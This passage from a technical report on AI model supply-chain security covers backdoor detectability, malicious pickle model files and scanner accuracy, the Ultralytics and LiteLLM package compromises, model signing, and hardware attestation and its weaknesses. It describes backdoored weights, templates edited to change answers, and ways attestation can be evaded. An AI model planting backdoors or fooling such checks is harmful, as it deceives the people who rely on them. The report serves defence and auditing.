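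None of these three proofs covers large language models, and all three assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. A malicious developer could do that, and so could an insider who replaces the approved weights. Someone who plants text on the web cannot, because the developer's training program determines the weights.

Khilar, however, cites an argument by Kaneko that an auditor with the weights should in principle be able to find a backdoor if the attacker could only supply training data. A backdoored model has to contain some rule for recognising its trigger. If poisoned examples can teach the model that rule, the rule is learnable, so the auditor should be able to reconstruct it. A rule that is too hard to learn, such as checking a cryptographic signature, would escape the auditor, but poisoned data couldn't install it. The argument doesn't supply a practical method for a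 model with hundreds of billions of weights.

According to another result that Khilar cites, a backdoor must reduce the model's accuracy on clean inputs to some extent, and the loss is greater when ordinary text often resembles the trigger. This gives attackers a reason to choose rare triggers, which ordinary testing is least likely to hit.

The proofs don't explain the failures seen in practice so far. The gradient searches in *ToxScreen* missed triggers as simple as "pls", which an auditor could have found by trying every token in the vocabulary.

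## Checking model files, packages and build records

A downloaded model can harm a user even if it never gives a bad answer. Some model files contain code that the computer runs while loading them, and the software packages that run a model can also contain malicious code. Engineers check for both much as they check other software, using scanners, signatures and records of how each file was built.

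### Why loading a model can run code

Many models come in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Most of these instructions only put numbers and text in the right places, but *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds that can cause harm. They can import a function from a Python library on the computer, call that function, or alter an object outside the model. Developers need such instructions to rebuild complicated models, but an attacker can use them to run operating-system commands while the model is loading.

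A safetensors file contains no instructions. It starts with a header that lists the name, number format, dimensions and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is the weights. The loading program copies them into memory, and the format has no way to specify a function call. The weights can still be backdoored, but loading the file doesn't run code chosen by whoever made it unless the loading program has a bug.

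Pickle remains common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Each was created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

One defence is a restricted loader, which refuses to import any function that isn't on an approved list. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has a loading mode that does this. Writing a complete list is difficult. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a test in which a restricted loader called PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models but also refused to load 51 of 252 harmless ones.

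### How well file scanners work

A scanner examines a file before anyone loads it. It finds the pickle instructions, which may be inside a compressed archive, and reads them without running them. It then checks the functions the file would import against a list of dangerous functions, a list of safe ones, or both.

A function's name is often not enough to judge whether its use is safe. For example, `getattr` looks up a named part of a Python object. Many of the popular YOLO image-recognition models use it legitimately during loading, but an attacker can use it to reach something dangerous. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 models that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe and found nothing malicious, although three widely used scanners, ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling, flagged all 21.

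Two studies from 2026 tested these scanners and introduced new ones. Ali and Case counted every file, while Qin and colleagues calculated error rates only for files that a scanner could read, so the table also shows how many files it couldn't read.

| Scanner | Missed, Ali and Case | False alarms, Ali and Case | Missed, Qin and colleagues | False alarms, Qin and colleagues | Unreadable, Qin and colleagues |
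|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 10.7% | 6.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 20.7% |
| PickleScan | 6.0% | 6.3% | 0% | 28.7% | 1.7% |
| Fickling | 97.6% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.5% | 1.1% |
| ModelAudit | 2.4% | 36.1% | – | – | – |
| ModelShield (Ali and Case's own) | 44.0% | 0% | – | – | – |
| DITTO (Qin and colleagues' own) | – | – | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |

The studies are not independent, since 83 of the 92 malicious models in the second came from the 84 used in the first. Even so, they got opposite results for Fickling on malicious files. The teams may have used different versions or treated crashes differently. They may also have defined an alarm differently, which would help explain the gap in PickleScan's false alarm rate. In both studies, Fickling flagged almost every sound model, so its warnings are useless on their own.

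DITTO reduces false alarms by checking how the file uses a function. It follows the file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, records what each suspicious function would receive and do, and uses a language model to judge whether this looks like normal loading. Its accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. When Qin and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1 nano, the scanner missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, though most of those 24 were harmless demonstrations of an attack. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also hide text in the file to mislead the language model. The scanner still caught the attack when the researchers tried this, which is encouraging, but they tried it only once.

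ModelShield loads the model in an isolated process, runs it on made-up input and records its requests to the operating system. It then looks for harmful sequences, such as reading a password file and sending a similar amount of data over the network. It raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84 malicious files. Of those, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, including 16 that only printed text. Another nine needed software or an operating system that the test machine didn't have. Many of the missed files were therefore harmless demonstrations, but a real attacker could write code that stays inactive on a test machine.

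### Malicious models on public sites

Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models that users had uploaded to three public sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. All 41 malicious models they found were among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600. They describe two as real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the computer and had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times when they found it. The other collected information about the computer and sent it out.

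Of the 41 models, ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. These figures leave out any malicious model that ModelShield missed, so nobody knows the true total. Ali and Case cite an earlier scan that found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face. That rate is about a third of theirs, but the scans used different methods, so the difference isn't evidence that attacks have become more common.

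If PickleScan had the 6.3% false alarm rate from Ali and Case's test, it would flag more than 6,000 sound models among the 105,000 while finding 23 of the 41 malicious ones. A reviewer who saw so many false alarms might start to ignore the scanner's warnings.

Hugging Face runs several scanners on each upload and shows the most severe label any of them gives, which helps because scanners cover different formats. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), researchers uploaded a test file in the newer format of Keras, another machine-learning library. The file contained code that opened a command shell. Protect AI's scanner missed it, but JFrog's scanner labelled malicious Keras files of this kind as unsafe. JFrog's scanner labelled other test files "not a model", and PickleScan labelled all the researchers' demonstration attacks "not a pickle". Users should read such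 labels as "not checked", not "safe". The Keras example also shows that avoiding pickle isn't enough, because some other formats can contain code.

Scanners that look for dangerous code can also overlook the smaller text files that accompany a language model. One is the chat template, which converts a conversation into the form the model expects and can add standing instructions. Configuration files set other aspects of how the software runs the model. Someone who edits these files can change the model's answers while its weights still match their approved hash. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers often sign the weights but treat templates and configuration files as ordinary code that anyone may modify. Signing and checking the whole release prevented the attack in that paper.

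### Two compromised software packages

Even a harmless model file needs other people's software to run. Most Python developers download this software from PyPI, the Python Package Index, and many projects install new versions automatically.

In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, the package many people use to run YOLO models. They took over the automated workflow that built the package and added a program that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The first malicious version, 8.3.41, appeared on 4 December. Users noticed unusually high processor use, according to Safety's *Critical Supply Chain Attack Targets Ultralytics AI Library*. The maintainers released a fix the next day, but they built it with the compromised workflow, so it contained the same malicious code. They then released a clean version, but on 7 December the attackers used a stolen access token to upload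 two more malicious ones. The malicious versions were available for over 12 hours in total, according to Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*.

Socket reports that the compromised workflow produced packages with valid attestations. On PyPI, an attestation is a signed statement of which project and workflow published a package. These attestations were correct, because the project's real workflow had built the malicious packages. They therefore couldn't warn users, but PyPI (2024) credits them with helping staff and outside researchers investigate the attack while it was happening. Rebuilding the package from its public source code on a clean machine and comparing the two would probably have revealed the added program. For the last two versions, accepting only releases from the project's usual workflow would probably have been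 enough, because the attackers had bypassed that workflow. The maintainers could also have revoked the token. In *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*, Schneier (2024) relays PyPI's advice that a project that now publishes through its workflow probably no longer needs its old tokens.

The second case involves LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use hundreds of language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which stole passwords and access keys. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) traces the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers were using to check their own software.

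LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the compromised packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) gives the same starting time but says PyPI quarantined the packages at 13:38, almost three hours later. Anyone who installed LiteLLM that day should assume the longer period. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says that FutureSearch, which is not part of the LiteLLM project, was the first to report the compromise to PyPI.

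Comparing the download with the hash on PyPI would not have helped, because the attackers had uploaded the malicious files to the official page. Pinning did help, because a developer who pins a package lists the exact version to install, ideally with its hash, and the installer ignores newer releases until somebody changes the list. LiteLLM says that its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was unaffected because its dependencies were pinned. However, pinning also delays security fixes until someone approves them.

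### Signing a model step by step

A signature lets users detect changes made after a developer released a model, wherever they downloaded it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for this in 2025, called OpenSSF Model Signing or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, and Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describe the process:

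1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, configuration files and templates. It can split very large files into parts and hash them in parallel.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, like the dataset manifests described earlier, and puts the list into a standard form so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key.
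4. It can also record the signature in a public log.
5. The developer publishes the signature as a separate file beside the model, so the model's own format doesn't have to change.
6. After downloading the model, the user's program verifies the signature, checks who made it, computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest. If any file differs, verification fails.

The developer can sign with a key it already has or through Sigstore, a free service that removes the need to protect a key for years. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a company account or the identity of an automated workflow, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the signature to that account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The public log proves that the signing happened, so users can still verify the model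 after the certificate expires.

Users also have to specify whose signature they expect, because anyone can sign a copy of a model with their own account and the signature will be valid.

IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* names the exact company account users should look for when checking Granite models up to version 4.2. The instructions for version 5.0 and later rely on a certificate from a commercial authority instead.

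The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking the signature after download and again just before loading the model, because somebody could change the files in between. Confirming that the signed file is the one running requires evidence from the machine itself. The signing tool is a Python package on PyPI, so NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* advises users to check the tool's hash before trusting its results.

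### How many models have signatures

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signed all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints it put on Hugging Face, although it still calls signing an experimental feature. OpenSSF describes an experiment with Kaggle, another model-sharing site, that linked each model to its author's identity.

The best available measurement of public models predates OMS and covers a different kind of signature, so we can't infer from it how many models have OMS signatures today. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted signed commits (recorded changes to a repository) on Hugging Face. Of 2.02 million commits in 2023, developers had signed about 1,240, or roughly 0.1%, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. The study also found that developers had signed 97.1% of files on Maven Central, a site for Java packages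 that requires signatures, while none of the three sites where signing was optional had a rate above 2%.

Signatures also protect users only if someone checks them. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators still have to set up this check by hand when their servers download models. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), a study of Sigstore's users, found other obstacles, including poor integration with existing tools and worries about what its public log reveals.

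### Compressed copies that no longer match

Many people who run a model on their own computer use a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Somebody other than the developer usually makes this copy. Quantization changes almost every byte of the weights, so the developer's signature no longer applies. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that signature doesn't show that they started from the developer's weights or converted them honestly.

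Users could check this by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face, all in the GGUF format. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, and all omitted the build environment, which includes the compiler and its floating-point settings. GGUF has no field for this information, which partly explains the omission.

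However, Liu and Tsai tried eight files from four repositories that had disclosed their other inputs, and worked out two missing details, a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the exact number format for each group of weights. With these details, they reproduced seven of the eight files bit for bit on the same type of processor. They also found that one compiler setting gave identical results on every platform they tested and raised the model's perplexity by only 0.06%. If the people who make quantized copies adopted that setting and published their inputs, users could verify many more of these copies.

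Accepting a close match would again allow some tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests, an attacker could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights without exceeding the normal differences between machines, and their statistical test missed a carefully targeted edit. Repeating the conversion exactly also won't reveal that a developer designed the original weights to misbehave only after quantization, because an honest conversion will reproduce the bad behaviour and the hashes will match.

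### Bills of materials and build records

A bill of materials lists the components of a software release, which a signature doesn't show. For an AI system, it can include the base model, training datasets, software packages, versions and licences. Two common formats are SPDX, an international standard, and CycloneDX, which has a version for machine learning called ML-BOM. When news of the LiteLLM attack broke, a company with complete bills of materials could have searched them for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 instead of inspecting every system.

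A bill of materials is only as complete as the information developers provide. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked the descriptions of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that 7.1% named any training dataset and 29.6% named a base model. Some of the rest had no base model, but every trained model has training data, so nobody outside the developer could write a full bill of materials for most public models. A bill of materials also can't show that a listed component is malicious until somebody discovers the problem.

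SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, covers how somebody built a file. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that an SLSA provenance record identifies the system that did the build, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components it used. The SLSA specification has four build levels:

| Build level | What it requires | What it adds |
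|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No assurance |
| 1 | A record of how the build was done | Helps find mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service that signs the record | Makes later changes to the record detectable |
| 3 | Separate builds that cannot affect each other or reach the signing key | Makes forgery during the build much harder |

With such a record, a user can reject a package that came from a developer's laptop when the project normally uses a build service. The record doesn't show that the source code or the build instructions were safe. For example, Ultralytics' official workflow built the first malicious packages, so an accurate record would have confirmed that they came from that workflow.

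Developers can describe a training run in the same way, with the datasets and starting weights as components and the finished weights as the result. But a signed training record is only the developer's claim until an auditor confirms it by replay or another method described earlier.

### Valid signatures on bad models

The Coalition for Secure AI says that consumers who trust a signer and find a valid signature can believe the signed information. This is reasonable for the hashes, which anyone can recompute. For claims about training data or test scores, the signature shows only who made the claim. The coalition notes that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A signature also doesn't show that the training was clean, as in the earlier example of a developer who unknowingly signed a backdoored model.

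A signature also doesn't cover anything that happened before signing. If a developer signs only at publication, an insider can replace the weights between the end of training and publication. The coalition therefore recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication. If the hashes differ, the developer has to explain what changed. Signing twice protects against someone with access to the stored files, but not against someone who controls the training system and can alter the weights before the first signature.

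Stolen accounts are harder to deal with. Sigstore's short-lived certificates leave no long-lasting key to steal, but an attacker who can log in as the developer, or who controls its build workflow, can get a new certificate and produce a valid signature. The signature then appears in the public log, where the developer can notice a release it didn't make if it monitors the log. Users may already have downloaded the model by then.

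After such a theft, users need to know which older releases they can still trust. LiteLLM's maintainers checked their previous 20 versions by hand. LiteLLM (2026) reports that a separate company also reviewed them and that neither review found signs of compromise. The maintainers also published SHA-256 hashes of the releases they had audited, so users could confirm that their copies matched.

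## Attesting what is running on the machine

Checking a model's hash and signature confirms that the right file is on disk, but not that the serving program loaded it. An operator can keep the approved weights in storage and run different ones. A checking program on the same computer can't prove which weights are loaded, because an intruder who controls the operating system can make it report the approved hash whatever is in memory. Customers of a remote service can verify even less, since both the files and the machine belong to the provider.

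Remote attestation uses protected hardware to record hashes of the software as it starts and to sign a report of them, which someone on another computer can verify. PyPI's attestations identify who published a package rather than what a machine is running.

### How a computer records what it starts

A computer starts in stages. Built-in firmware starts a small program called the bootloader, the bootloader starts the core of the operating system (the kernel), and the kernel starts everything else. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it and adds the hash to a protected register. Software can't overwrite this register, only extend it, which replaces its value with a hash of the old value and the new measurement. If the register starts at 0, then:

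R₁ = H(0 followed by H(bootloader))

R₂ = H(R₁ followed by H(kernel))

R₃ = H(R₂ followed by H(serving program))

If an intruder has altered the kernel, the bootloader records the altered kernel's hash before running it, so R₂ and R₃ differ from the expected values. The altered kernel can add more measurements, but finding one that restores the register to its expected value is impractical.

Nothing measures the first stage, so the chain depends on a root of trust, which is hardware or firmware that an attacker can't change. Measured boot also doesn't prevent bad software from starting. Secure boot is meant to do that by blocking any program without an approved signature. Many systems use both.

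The measurement has to cover settings as well as code. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model server whose measurement includes the kernel, the command line that sets its options, and the temporary file system the kernel uses while starting. A program in that file system then verifies the disk, which extends the check to the serving software stored there. Encrypting the disk is not always enough. The security firm Trail of Bits found that weaknesses in the disk encryption of several protected systems let anyone with access to the disks read and modify their contents.

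### Checking the record from another computer

To check the machine, the verifier, which may be a customer's own software, goes through these steps:

1. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The hardware signs a report containing the challenge, the measurements, its firmware version and a public key that the measured software has just created. It signs with an attestation key that software on the machine can't read.
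3. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. It confirms that the report contains its own challenge and an acceptable firmware version.
5. It compares the measurements with reference values that the software's publisher has released.
6. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts its data with the public key from the report and sends it.

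Without the challenge, an operator could save a genuine report, change the software, and keep presenting the old report. The public key prevents an operator from obtaining a genuine report from one machine and answering the user from another. The matching secret key exists only in the measured software, so no other machine can decrypt data encrypted with the public key.

The sixth step can also protect a developer who rents computers. The developer uploads encrypted weights and releases the decryption key only after the machine has passed attestation.

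A valid report shows which software the machine loaded. If an attacker later exploits a bug in that software, the measurements may not change.

### Protected environments on processors and GPUs

In an ordinary data centre, the operator's software, called the host, can read and alter the memory of every program it runs. So the operator could let the approved software start, collect a good report, and then change the weights in memory. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are hardware features that prevent this by isolating and encrypting a program's memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

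A language model does most of its arithmetic on a GPU, so the protection has to extend there too. Cai and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, available in its Hopper and Blackwell generations, protect their own memory and set up an encrypted channel to the processor. The main serving program still runs on the processor, so the GPU feature can't work alone and a verifier needs to check both chips.

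Weights are usually too large to include in the startup image. In Cai and colleagues' design, the measured serving program hashes the weights when it loads them and confirms that a model with a given name always has the same hash. Anyone can calculate the right hash for an open model. Customers of a private model can't see its weights, but they can use the hash to confirm that the weights haven't changed since an earlier check. They can't tell whether an outside laboratory tested those same weights unless the laboratory published the hash.

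An operator can also attest the system prompt, chat template and filter settings by listing their hashes in the measured configuration. If the prompt is secret, customers can still detect a change, though they can't judge whether the original was acceptable.

Cai and colleagues use the key pair created inside the TEE to secure the connection. This assures the user at the time, but it leaves little to show anyone else later. For lasting evidence, the serving program could use a key of this kind to sign each response:

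signature = Sign(secret key, H(prompt, response, hash of the weights, time))

Anyone with the prompt, the response and the attestation report could then confirm that the attested program produced the response from those weights, and that nobody edited it afterwards. The recorded time is only as reliable as the machine's clock, which the host may control.

### One request through Apple's Private Cloud Compute

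Apple uses attestation for requests that are too demanding for the model on a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the service, known as PCC, which originally ran only on servers with Apple's own chips. A request goes through the following stages:

1. Before a software release goes into use, Apple adds its measurements to a public log in which nobody can delete or change an entry without detection.
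2. A user's device prepares a request containing the prompt, the chosen model and its settings. It contacts PCC through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's internet address.
3. A load balancer, which distributes work among the servers, offers the device a small group of them. It doesn't know who the user is, so it can't steer a particular person to a compromised server.
4. The device checks each server's certificate and compares its attested measurements with the public log.
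5. The device encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it. If none passes, it sends nothing.
6. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The servers also run only code that Apple has signed, and have no remote login for administrators. Apple designed all this mainly for privacy, but an operator who can't add code or log in also has fewer ways to tamper with an answer.

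Apple promises to publish the software for each release within 90 days of its log entry, so devices may use a release before outside researchers can inspect it. A malicious release would leave a permanent record, but researchers might not discover it until it had handled many requests. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, also from Apple, describes tools for downloading each release and running it on a Mac, and a reward of up to $100,000 for running unattested code on PCC.

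In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps its own permanent ledger of the Google hardware involved. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation must rely on hardware from at least two independent vendors. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) points out that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would therefore not be enough. Apple doesn't say whether the rule also applies to a component that could alter an answer but not leak data. Apple also said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

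### What independent auditors found

The *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) gives an independent auditor's opinion on how Apple prepares its servers. Each server must pass five checks before it receives a certificate, and Apple's tool compares the server's measurements with the public log. The auditor concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. This supports the certificates in step 4 but little else. The auditor expressly gave no opinion on the integrity of Apple's AI services and did not examine physical security at other companies' data centres. The audit period also ended before Apple announced the extension to Google's data centres.

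Audits of WhatsApp's Private Processing are more revealing, because the auditors looked for flaws in the attestation itself. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a method similar to Apple's, in which the phone checks a server's measurements against a third party's record before sending it messages for an AI model to summarise. The servers use AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

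Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, from a 12-week review. The table shows the findings most relevant to attestation. Some details come from heise online's *Writing Help*.

| What attestation requires | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| A recent report | Nothing guaranteed that the report was fresh |
| A genuine firmware version | The software did not check the reported version against the chip's certificate |
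| A machine that belongs to the service | A report from any suitable AMD chip could pass, including one compromised elsewhere |
| Measurement of everything that affects the software | The host could inject code through environment variables and hardware-description tables |
| Checks on both processor and GPU | The system at first had no security checks on its GPUs |
| A software image that outsiders can rebuild | Outsiders could not reproduce the virtual machine's image |

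The servers also loaded their models from pickle files, which can run code when they are loaded. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the eight high-severity problems could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees. heise online reports that Meta fixed most of the critical flaws before launch.

Most of the flaws in the table came from how Meta's engineers used the hardware, not from the chips. A provider's statement that its model runs in a TEE is therefore weak evidence unless somebody has also checked the verification steps. NCC Group's *WhatsApp Message Summarization Report* (2025), which covers a separate audit with 21 findings, also advises caution about the hardware, because the AMD and NVIDIA protections are fairly new and have imperfect records.

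Some services with similar aims offer users less to verify. For the first release of its Private AI Compute, Google relied on an outside auditor's approval of the design and said it planned to add more attestation later. NCC Group (2025), which reviewed the system, considered its coverage of all the components reasonable but noted limitations for a few, including the attestation between the front-end servers and the model servers.

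### Speed on a confidential GPU

Cai and colleagues measured the overhead of this protection on a single NVIDIA H100. They ran the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3 8B Instruct with vLLM, a common serving program, over an encrypted connection.

| Measure | Simultaneous requests | With TEE | Without TEE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 71 ms | 65 ms | 9.2% longer |
| Time to first token | 64 | 79 ms | 68 ms | 16.2% longer |
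| Tokens per second | 1 | 99 | 117 | 15.4% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 943 | 971 | 2.9% fewer |

Cai and colleagues consider the last row the most relevant to providers, who handle many requests at once and charge by the token. The 3% loss is small compared with the overhead of other ways of proving a computation. But the server produced only about eight times as many tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests as with one, so something other than the GPU may have been limiting the speed. If so, the protection could slow a better-tuned server by more than 3%. The test also did not cover models spread over several GPUs, where the data passing between GPUs would need protection too.

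### Using attestation against model substitution

Cai and colleagues looked for a way to catch providers who advertise one model and serve a cheaper one. They found that methods based on the model's answers often missed a quantized copy, and that a provider could defeat some of them by substituting the model on only some requests. Attestation handles partial substitution because the customer's software can check every connection, and the check fails if a request goes to an unapproved machine.

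They conclude that TEEs offer the most robust defence against model substitution through software. They base this on the hardware's design, since they built a working service and measured its speed but did not attack it. They acknowledge that the method needs the provider's cooperation. A provider who saves money by serving a smaller model has little reason to offer attestation unless customers insist on it.

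Customers also have to check that the reference values represent what the provider claims. Cai and colleagues say that this requires the serving program to be open source, although the weights can stay private. An open, attested program could also make it harder to inflate the bill if it counted the tokens and signed the total. *IMMACULATE* (2026) argues that charging for more tokens than the model used is a worse problem than substitution, because it leaves no trace in the answer.

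### Connecting a measurement to source code

A measurement is a hash, so a match only shows that the machine loaded the expected software. Someone still has to read the source code and decide whether it is safe. They also need to confirm that the code they read produced the software with that hash, which is difficult.

A compiler turns source code into the program that a computer runs. Compiling the same source twice often gives different bytes, because the result can include the time, the names of folders or the order in which the computer happened to list the files. A different compiler version can also change it. In a reproducible build, the developer fixes or removes all these differences and publishes the exact tools and settings. A reviewer can then:

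1. Read the source code.
2. Compile it with the published tools and assemble the complete startup image.
3. Calculate the measurement that this image should produce.
4. Compare the result with the published reference value and with the value in the machine's attestation report.

If all three values agree, the machine started the software that the reviewer read. Several people can repeat the build on separate computers, which makes it harder for one compromised build machine to add something unnoticed. But if they all use the same compromised compiler, they will all get the same bad program.

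Without a reproducible build, reviewers have to inspect the compiled program. Apple takes this approach for most of PCC, publishing all the compiled software but the source code of only certain security components. Reading compiled code takes more skill and time than reading source code, but reviewers examine the same files that the servers run. NCC Group says that fully verifiable transparency for WhatsApp's system would require all its files to be open source and covered by attestation.

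Each software update needs a new reference value, and somebody has to review the changes before customers have a reason to trust the new version. If a provider updates its servers every week, reviewers can easily fall behind.

### Models that run on many machines

At 16 bits per weight, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of ten 80-gigabyte GPUs. One answer may therefore depend on several computers, each with its own processors, GPUs, network cards and firmware. A single unmeasured component could change the answer.

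A phone can't practically check all of these for every request. According to the contents list of Apple's security guide, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, PCC servers check one another's attestations on behalf of the user's device. The user relies on the first server's software to reject an altered server. That software is attested too, but a mistake in its checking code could let an altered server join without the user's device receiving a wrong measurement.

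### Physical attacks and trust in the chip maker

Every attestation report depends on a signing key that a manufacturer has certified. As Cai and colleagues put it, the customer trusts the integrity of the hardware maker instead of the provider's honesty. If a manufacturer certified a false key, or an attacker extracted a real one, whoever held the key could sign a report stating that a machine was running any software they chose.

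In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* traces all three to deterministic encryption, which always produces the same result from the same data and key. The chip makers had assumed that encrypted memory would stay secure despite this, but it did not against attackers with physical access to the machine. Encryption that produces a different result each time resists such attacks.

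One of the three, TEE.fail, can extract attestation keys from machines that use Intel's TDX or its older SGX. It also defeats the protections of AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. A report signed with a stolen key passes the signature check and can contain a fresh challenge and the correct measurements.

Intel and AMD replied that their products do not cover physical attacks of this kind. That answer is reasonable for a company that guards its own machines and fears remote intruders, but it is much less help to a customer who suspects the provider of substituting a model, because the provider owns the machines and can open them.

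A list of approved machines can limit the damage from a stolen key. If the verifier accepts reports only from chips on the list, a key extracted from a chip bought elsewhere is useless. WhatsApp's system lacked this protection at first because it accepted any suitable AMD chip. Apple's ledger of Google's hardware serves a similar purpose, and Apple also photographs the components of its own servers before sealing them and fitting tamper switches. None of this protects customers from a provider who keeps the list and attacks a machine on it. For that, customers would need an outside party to control access to the hardware, or a check that doesn't depend on the provider's hardware, such as recomputing some of the outputs elsewhere.

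## Recomputing outputs to check which model produced them

A verifier who has a copy of a model's weights can check whether that model produced a provider's outputs without trusting the provider's hardware. The verifier runs a random sample of past requests through a reference implementation (a trusted copy of the model and its software) and compares the results with the provider's answers. If the provider served a smaller model, a quantized copy or altered weights, the results should differ. The check can't reveal a backdoor in the approved weights, because the verifier's copy would contain it too.

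Checking an answer takes less time than generating it. A model has to generate text one token at a time, but the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens in one pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single pass often processes three to five times as many tokens per second, while *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports a speedup of up to 100 times. The verifier's model predicts each token from the provider's earlier tokens instead of its own, so one differing token doesn't spoil the comparison for the rest of the answer.

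### Why identical requests get different answers

The simplest check is to generate the answer again and look for an exact match, but honest providers would often fail it. Thinking Machines asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each token, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. The company got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

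The main cause was variation in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. A change in batch size can make the server's kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, add numbers in a different order, and the rounding difference occasionally changes a token. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which users can't see or control.

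Hardware and software can also change the results. Cankaya found that NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs, which share a design, gave identical results, but that an A100 and an H100 did not. Upgrading CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed one model's internal numbers by 1% to 5%.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the choice of expert can depend on the other requests in the batch, because each expert may have limited capacity. In Cankaya's tests, the number of other requests often affected an answer but their content never did, so this problem may not arise with common serving software. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found that content did matter in software that converts text into embeddings. That software used an 8-bit number format whose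 scale depended on the whole batch, and the other inputs changed the results by up to 0.03.

### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, engineers can use one version of the kernel for every batch. Attention is harder, because the kernel often has to divide a long text among the GPU's cores to run quickly. In an ordinary kernel, the number of pieces depends on how much other work the GPU has. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each piece instead. For example, it always splits 1,000 earlier tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' answers were identical.

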